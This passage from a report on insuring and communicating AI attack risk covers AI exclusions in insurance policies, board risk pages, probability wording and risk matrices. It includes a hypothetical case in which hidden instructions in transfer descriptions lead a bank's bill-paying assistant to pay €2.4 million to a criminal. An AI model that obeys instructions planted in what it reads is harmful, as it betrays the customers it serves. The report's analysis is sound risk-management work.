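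Under these clauses, coverage can depend on the type of model. If a manipulated chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the insurer can cite CG 40 47 to refuse the claim. The same clause shouldn't apply to a car that misreads a sign because of a sticker, since a sign reader recognises images rather than generating them. But the forms define generative AI broadly enough to include some automated decision-making tools, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, so an insurer might still try to apply the clause.

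The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from the use of AI "by any person or entity". Read literally, that wording could include the attacker. If a criminal used AI to write a malicious prompt, as Cato's researchers did when they tested Copilot, Berkley could argue that the exclusion applies even to a victim who uses no AI. Courts usually interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer, so Berkley might well lose that argument, but the victim would have to pay for the lawsuit first.

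Other insurers have chosen narrower wording. A Hamilton Select professional liability policy excludes claims involving the insured company's own use of generative AI. According to aicentral, AIG asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims but said it had no plans to use the exclusion yet. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that exclusions will spread to directors' and professional liability policies.

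Insurers fear that a single weakness could affect thousands of customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but worry about a failure in a widely used model that leads to claims from every business that relies on it.

Some insurers now sell separate cover for AI. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That would be enough for most of the companies in this report's examples, but it would cover only a fifth of the $250 million malware loss. Two start-ups, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and Testudo, work with the Lloyd's of London insurance market. Testudo's chief executive says the biggest laboratories want billions of dollars of cover, which isn't available. Insurers often test a model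 before they cover it, so a buyer may also get an outside opinion of its weaknesses. The buyer should check that "errors" includes those caused by an attacker.

The cases that commentators cite don't show whether an insurer would have to pay under these policies after someone manipulates a model. A solar company is suing Google for more than $110 million because an AI summary invented a lawsuit against the company, and Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot made up, but nobody attacked either model. The engineering firm Arup lost £20 million to criminals who used a deepfake video call to fool its employees, not an AI system.

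### An assistant pays a thief

Suppose a bank in the EU offers a bill-paying assistant built on a supplier's language model. A criminal sends 300 customers two cents each, with hidden instructions in the transfer description, as in the Bunq demonstration. When each customer later asks the assistant to pay the rent, it sends €8,000 to the criminal instead. The criminal takes €2.4 million in total without stealing a password or breaking into a server.

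The customers ask the bank for their money back. European banks generally have to refund payments that a customer didn't authorise. The bank may reply that the customers authorised the assistant to pay on their behalf, and that its terms make them responsible for the assistant's mistakes. The customers will answer that they authorised a payment to a landlord, not to a thief. Their argument seems stronger, but the law on payments by AI agents is unsettled. Product liability law won't help them, because they lost only money. The AI Act's security duty probably won't either, since an assistant that pays bills is unlikely to count as high-risk.

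If the bank refunds them, it can try to recover the money from the supplier. The bank pays €500,000 a year for the model, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at that amount. The supplier may refuse to pay even this much, arguing that the bank chose to let the model send money even though it reads messages from strangers. The bank could also claim that the supplier was negligent in not testing for such an attack, but a court might apply the cap to that claim too.

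The bank then contacts its insurers. The cyber insurer says nobody entered the bank's systems. The crime insurer says its policy covers tricks on employees, not on programs. Even if the crime insurer accepts the claim, it and the bank may disagree about whether the 300 thefts count as one event or many. Under the policy, the bank must pay the first €10,000 of each event. If the thefts are separate events, each is below €10,000 and the insurer pays nothing. If they are a single event, the bank pays €10,000 once.

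The possible results are far apart, even before legal costs:

| Outcome | Customers | Bank | Supplier | Bank's insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customers authorised the payments | €2,400,000 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| The bank refunds them and recovers nothing | €0 | €2,400,000 | €0 | €0 |
| The bank refunds them and the supplier pays up to its cap | €0 | €1,900,000 | €500,000 | €0 |
| The supplier pays up to its cap and the insurer accepts one event | €0 | €10,000 | €500,000 | €1,890,000 |

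The supplier may have professional liability insurance that covers its €500,000, unless that policy also has an AI exclusion. If the bank's insurer pays first, it can usually claim against the supplier in the bank's place, but the same cap applies.

The bank's managers should hear the €2.4 million figure first, because customers will want refunds within days, while the other disputes could take years. They should also know that the first row would be a poor result for the bank, since customers who lose a month's rent through its own assistant will probably leave. Before renewing its policies, the bank can describe this theft to each insurer and ask for a written answer on whether it would pay and whether it would count the theft as one event or 300.

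## How should the risk be put to the people who decide?

*Where Are We On Cyber?* (Opdenbusch, Hielscher and Sasse, 2025) quotes a company director who imagines having two minutes to explain the whole company's security to the board. The board needs to know which decision an attacker could corrupt, who would do it, how likely and how bad that is, and how soon anyone would notice. It also needs to know what the company could do about it, what that would cost, and what it is being asked to decide. It doesn't need to understand how an evasion attack works, which would take more than two minutes to explain.

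All of this fits on one page. The example is for the risk committee of the card issuer in the section on losses, and all its figures are invented. It is based on the technical finding that "a black-box evasion attack reduces the fraud classifier's detection rate from 90% to 60%".

| Line | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision at risk | What the model decides | Whether to approve a card payment |
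| Attacker | Who would gain, and what they need | Fraudsters with stolen card numbers |
| How likely | A frequency, with a range | In about 25 of 100 years like next year (range 22 to 30) |
| How bad | The usual loss and the rare one | €90,000 in 20 of those years and €1.2 million in the other five. Average over all 100 years: €77,000 (range €41,000 to €135,000) |
| How soon noticed | Time until someone spots the errors | Three months |
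| What can be done | The best option, its cost and the remaining risk | Daily checks of approved payments, for €30,000 a year. The team would notice in ten days, and the average loss would fall to €8,500 |
| Confidence | High, moderate or low, and why | Low, because nobody knows how fast fraudsters share a new method |
| Main assumption | The one most likely to change the answer | Without the checks, noticing takes three months |
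| Choice | A question the reader can answer today | Pay for the checks, or accept the risk until June? |

The ranges come from varying the yearly chance of a large episode between 2% and 10%. The checks would save about €37,000 a year at the low end and €120,000 at the high end. The committee can therefore approve them despite the low confidence, provided it accepts the three-month figure.

A risk report can easily leave out how long an attack would go unnoticed. Shukla, Parada and Pearlson (2021), in *Cybersecurity Management of AI Systems*, held 20 interviews at 15 organisations and found that people struggle to tell an attacked model from a faulty one. Companies often use machine learning because it finds things they didn't expect, so a strange answer isn't proof of an attack. Some reports may need to give two times, one for noticing the errors and one for working out that somebody caused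 them.

### A hospital and an army

The same points can also go into a short statement. The figures in the next two are invented as well.

A hospital's testers report that "text hidden in an image raises the model's miss rate from 25% to 60%". The medical director could read this instead:

> A blackmailer or a dishonest employee at another clinic could alter scans so that our reading assistant reports a tumour as healthy tissue. We can't say how likely this is, because we know of no confirmed case. If it happened to every scan from one clinic, we would expect to miss two to four more cancers a year, out of about eight. We might not find out for a year. We are fairly confident about the harm, but our estimate assumes that our radiologists accept the assistant's answer. If they read outside scans before seeing that answer, they should catch most of these tumours, but this would take about 200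 extra hours a year. Should we start doing this?

An army's testers report that "striped paint reduces detector recall from 0.8 to 0.5". The commander could read this:

> The enemy can paint stripes on supply trucks to hide them from our drones' software. Tonight's trucks are likely (60–80%) to have stripes. If 20 striped trucks come, the software will flag about 10 (range 8 to 13) instead of the usual 16. We have moderate confidence in this estimate because it assumes the paint works at night as it did in our daylight test. We won't know which trucks we missed until they have unloaded. Two crews watching the video themselves could find about four more, but they would have to leave the bridge unwatched. Do you want to move the crews?

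### Words and numbers

The commander gets a number after "likely" because people interpret such words differently. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) includes survey data in which the median reading was 70% for "likely" and 20% for "unlikely". "Highly unlikely" had a median of 5% but a spread of 17 percentage points. Wolters Kluwer cites a 2009 study by Budescu and colleagues in which "very likely" covered probabilities from 43% to 99%.

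Averages hide much of this variation. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a synthesis of 20 studies in which different groups broadly agreed on what most of 52 expressions meant, with "possible" as the main exception. But a report goes to a few directors, whose interpretations may all be far from the average. *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) found consensus only on the most extreme words, such as "never". People who regularly estimated probabilities agreed with one another no more than other people did. Nationality can matter too. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) reports that German accountants gave the probability words in international accounting standards significantly lower values than American accountants did.

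The same paper cites evidence that people reason better when they get both a word and a number, and the Dutch study also recommends giving at least a number. Including a number matters even more if a language model drafts the report, because *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) finds that models and people use probability words differently.

A risk report needs to state likelihood and confidence separately. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces the US intelligence agencies' rules, which use "likely" to describe the event and "high", "moderate" or "low" to describe the quality of the evidence. An analyst can have high confidence that an attack is unlikely, or low confidence that it is likely, and a commander might respond differently to each.

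The way a probability is written can also mislead people. More people misjudge which of two risks is larger when the risks are written as "1 in 40" and "1 in 250" than when they are written as 25 and 4 out of 1,000. Pighin et al. (2023) found that the "1 in X" format can even lead people to choose an option that is worse on average, although the effect disappeared when the options differed more. The bank's page therefore gives every likelihood as a number of years out of 100.

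Frequencies also make it easier to see how many alarms will be false. *What's right with risk matrices?* (Talbot, 2017) describes a study in which medical professionals considered an HIV test that is right 99.99% of the time, used on a group of men in which one in 10,000 is infected. Most misjudged the chance that a man who tests positive has the virus. The answer is easier to see by counting people. Out of 10,000 men, one infected man and one healthy man test positive, so the chance is about 50%. Similarly, if ten payments in 10,000 are attacks, and an alarm catches nine of them but also flags 1% of honest payments, it will go off about 109 times, and only nine of those alarms will be real.

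### The red, amber and green grid

Many boards see risks on a matrix, a grid that plots likelihood against impact and colours high risks red and low risks green. Tony Cox published the best-known criticism of these matrices in 2008. According to Talbot's summary, a matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher.

A risk matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a bank calls a yearly chance "low" up to 20% and a loss "small" up to €1 million. A 19% chance of losing €900,000 is low and small, so it goes in a green cell. A 1% chance of losing €1.1 million is low but large, so it goes in an amber cell. Yet the green risk costs an average of €171,000 a year and the amber one €11,000. Cox warned that when frequent risks tend to be small and rare ones large, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. Attacks on models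 may well follow that pattern.

People also introduce errors when they use a risk grid. According to Wolters Kluwer, about 75% of probability ratings in one analysis fell in the middle three of five levels, so the five-by-five grid was closer to a three-by-three. Colour can also distort choices. The Winton Centre, a research group at Cambridge, found that people favoured actions that moved a risk into a cell of a different colour, and highly numerate people were the most prone to this. The centre recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform.

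Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested the grids on 2,699 members of the British public, using invented flood risks. In the first experiment, people who saw a standard matrix answered 7.6 of 18 comparison questions correctly, and people who read a short paragraph answered 7.2, a difference that could easily be chance. Changing the labels made much more difference. In the second experiment, where each level was five times the one below, people answered 10.4 questions correctly when the levels were labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, and 7.6 when they were labelled 1 to 5. A board that keeps its matrix should at least change the labels to show how much larger each level is than the one below.

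Talbot, who helped build a commercial risk-assessment platform, makes a reasonable case for keeping the matrix. It starts discussion in a workshop and shows which risks need attention first. The order of the third and fourth risks hardly matters if both will get attention. He also argues that most of the flaws appear only when people use a matrix alone, without a precise description of each risk or a comparison of costs and benefits. For example, "data poisoning" is too vague to rate, but "a labeller at our supplier plants a backdoor that approves fraudulent claims" is specific enough. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* similarly favours treating the colours as indicators rather than rules.

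*Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) tries to repair the method by setting out a way to issue warnings from a matrix and then score the forecasters against what happened, with rainfall in Sydney as an example. Attacks on any one company's models are probably too rare for such scores to mean much yet.

A risk matrix is good enough for cutting 50 possible attacks down to ten, but the bank's committee can't use one to decide whether to spend €30,000, because an amber square doesn't show how much the spending would reduce the risk.

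### Reading a loss-exceedance chart

A loss-exceedance chart shows the chance of losing more than any given amount in a year. To read it, pick an amount on the horizontal axis, go up to the curve, then across to the chance on the vertical axis. These are some points on the card issuer's chart:

| Loss in a year | Chance of losing more, now | Chance with daily checks |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | 25% | 25% |
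| €50,000 | 25% | 5% |
| €100,000 | 5% | 5% |
| €800,000 | 5% | 0% |
| €1.2 million | 0% | 0% |

This curve has steps because the issuer considered only two sizes of episode. Simulating thousands of years would give a smooth curve. The 0% at the end means only that the model contains no larger loss.

The committee can add its own limits to the chart. If it accepts no more than a 2% chance of losing more than its €800,000 reserve, the present curve exceeds that limit, but the curve with daily checks stays within it. The chart covers only one year, and a loss with a 5% chance of happening each year has about a 40% chance of happening at least once in ten years.

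Direct tests of how well managers read these charts are hard to find. The nearest evidence concerns logarithmic scales, which loss charts often use to fit thousands and millions on one axis. Each step on such a scale multiplies the amount, often by ten. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey in which 93% of professional ecologists correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales but only 56% did so with logarithmic ones. Printing two or three points in words beside the chart is an easy precaution against misreading.

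### Specialists and boards

A clear page won't help if nobody asks about it. Opdenbusch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior people at large British companies in 2021, including directors, executives and heads of security. Boards mostly decided whether the security budget was big enough. Some directors avoided technical questions for fear of looking ignorant, which left the security chiefs to choose what the board heard. One security chief had to tell his board that he needed less money and more questioning. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited partly through a network linked to the UK's cybersecurity agency, so these companies may take security more seriously than most.

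*Inexpert Supervision*, an American study based on interviews with 20 directors and 18 security executives and consultants, had similar findings. Directors without expertise tended to ask questions like "How are we doing?" and thought their oversight was adequate, but directors with expertise disagreed. Those without expertise were also worse at noticing when a security chief had filtered a report.

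Security chiefs contribute to the problem. One, in the British study *'Cyber security is a dark art'* (2022), compared explaining risk to colleagues with talking to children. Nodehi, Huygh and colleagues (2025), in *A Contingency View of CISO–Board Interactions in Information Security Governance*, write that most security chiefs lack direct access to the board. One in the British study had to brief the finance director, who presented the material to the board and brought back its questions.

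AI seems to have added some distrust between executives and security teams. The FAIR Institute quotes Omar Khawaja, head of security at the software company Databricks, as saying that in more than half of his conversations with executives outside security, they asked him not to tell the security team what they were doing with AI. This is one man's impression, but security teams can't report the risks of models they don't know about.

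These studies concern cybersecurity in general. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* is about attacks on models, but it compares professionals with students and doesn't include boards. Of the 12 professionals in its online survey, five had encountered security weaknesses in machine learning projects. About two thirds expected security measures to affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or general performance. The researchers also gave 15 students two hacking puzzles. Twelve solved the easier one, but nobody solved the harder one, which required poisoning a chatbot's training data. Afterwards, more students saw a connection between machine learning and security.

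The paper's own figures don't support its main claim that professionals with a security background worry more about these attacks, while a background in machine learning makes no difference. A p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least as unusual as the observed one if there were no real link. The paper instead calculates the chance of the exact pattern it observed, which is much smaller. Recalculating from its tables gives p-values of about 0.80 for security experience and 0.07 for security education, both above the usual limit of 0.05. Only one of the seven people with security education called security extremely relevant to machine learning, compared with three of the five without it.

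The board studies suggest some practical steps. A report should end with a choice, because a board that hears only an update will probably ask about the budget again. SecureWorld's *The Board Meeting Is Working. Why the Governance Underneath It Isn't* describes a security vendor's survey in which half of boards had made no explicit decision in the past year to accept, reduce or transfer a cyber risk. One security chief in the British study goes through the details with the audit committee chair before each meeting, which gives at least one director time to ask basic questions in private. Someone outside the security team should also check the report's main assumption, since directors may not be able to tell if the author has chosen a convenient one.

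### Common faults

Putting the attack success rate on the "how likely" line makes the whole page misleading, because a committee that reads "40%" there will expect a loss in two years out of five.

Some reports give only the worst case. For the card issuer, that would be an extra €1.8 million in losses if every fraudster used the attack all year, a scenario the issuer had already ruled out. Heard and Rakow (2022), in *Examining Insensitivity to Probability in Evidence-Based Communication of Relative Risks*, studied people's tendency to discount probabilities when a scenario stirs strong feelings. A frightening story, such as one about a missed cancer, should therefore come with the number of patients it might happen to, or a plain statement that nobody knows it.

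Extra decimals make a guess look like a measurement. *CORTEX* (2025), a method for scoring AI risks, gives "Adversarial AI Use Across Infrastructure Lifecycle" a score of 0.512 and a simulated median of 0.5112. The method's designers chose the input weights, several of which are 0.15. Raising an input with that weight from 0.7 to 0.8 would add 0.015 to the score, so even the second decimal depends on judgement. "About €77,000" is precise enough for the issuer's average, and giving a range of €40,000 to €140,000 would be more honest.

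Loss figures from another sector often involve a different attacker and a different way of losing money. The $77 million in fake Chinese tax invoices cannot be used to estimate what a hospital or a lender would lose to an evasion attack. If the only available figure comes from another sector, the report should name its source and explain why the two cases are similar.

A report can also hide that nobody can estimate a risk, usually by calling it "medium". It would be more useful to work out how likely the attack would have to be for a control to pay for itself. Suppose a control costs €20,000 a year and would prevent a loss of €1 million. It is worth buying if the chance of that loss is above 2% a year. The committee then only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 2%.

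### After a test or an incident

The author should date each version and show the old and new figures side by side. A new test usually changes only the estimated share of attacks that succeed, not how many people are expected to try or how soon anyone would notice. An attack on another company may change the likelihood, while an attack on the company itself can change almost every line. A listed company has another reason to keep the old versions, because investors may later ask what the board knew.

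Suppose the card issuer's committee puts off its decision, an episode then happens, and the fraud team notices it after 20 days instead of three months. If 20 days is typical, the large loss falls from €1.17 million to €260,000, and the average loss from about €77,000 a year to €17,000.

The episode also makes another one look more likely. An episode is four times as likely if the yearly chance is 40%, the issuer's higher figure, than if it is 10%, the lower one. The estimated yearly chance therefore rises from 25% to 34%, and the average yearly loss rises to about €23,000. Daily checks would halve that loss, saving less than €12,000 a year, at a cost of €30,000.

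The figures on the new page therefore no longer justify buying the checks. But the team may have been lucky to notice the attack so quickly. At the new likelihood, the checks are worth buying if the team would normally take more than about 36 days to notice an attack. The committee should see that figure before it changes its mind.
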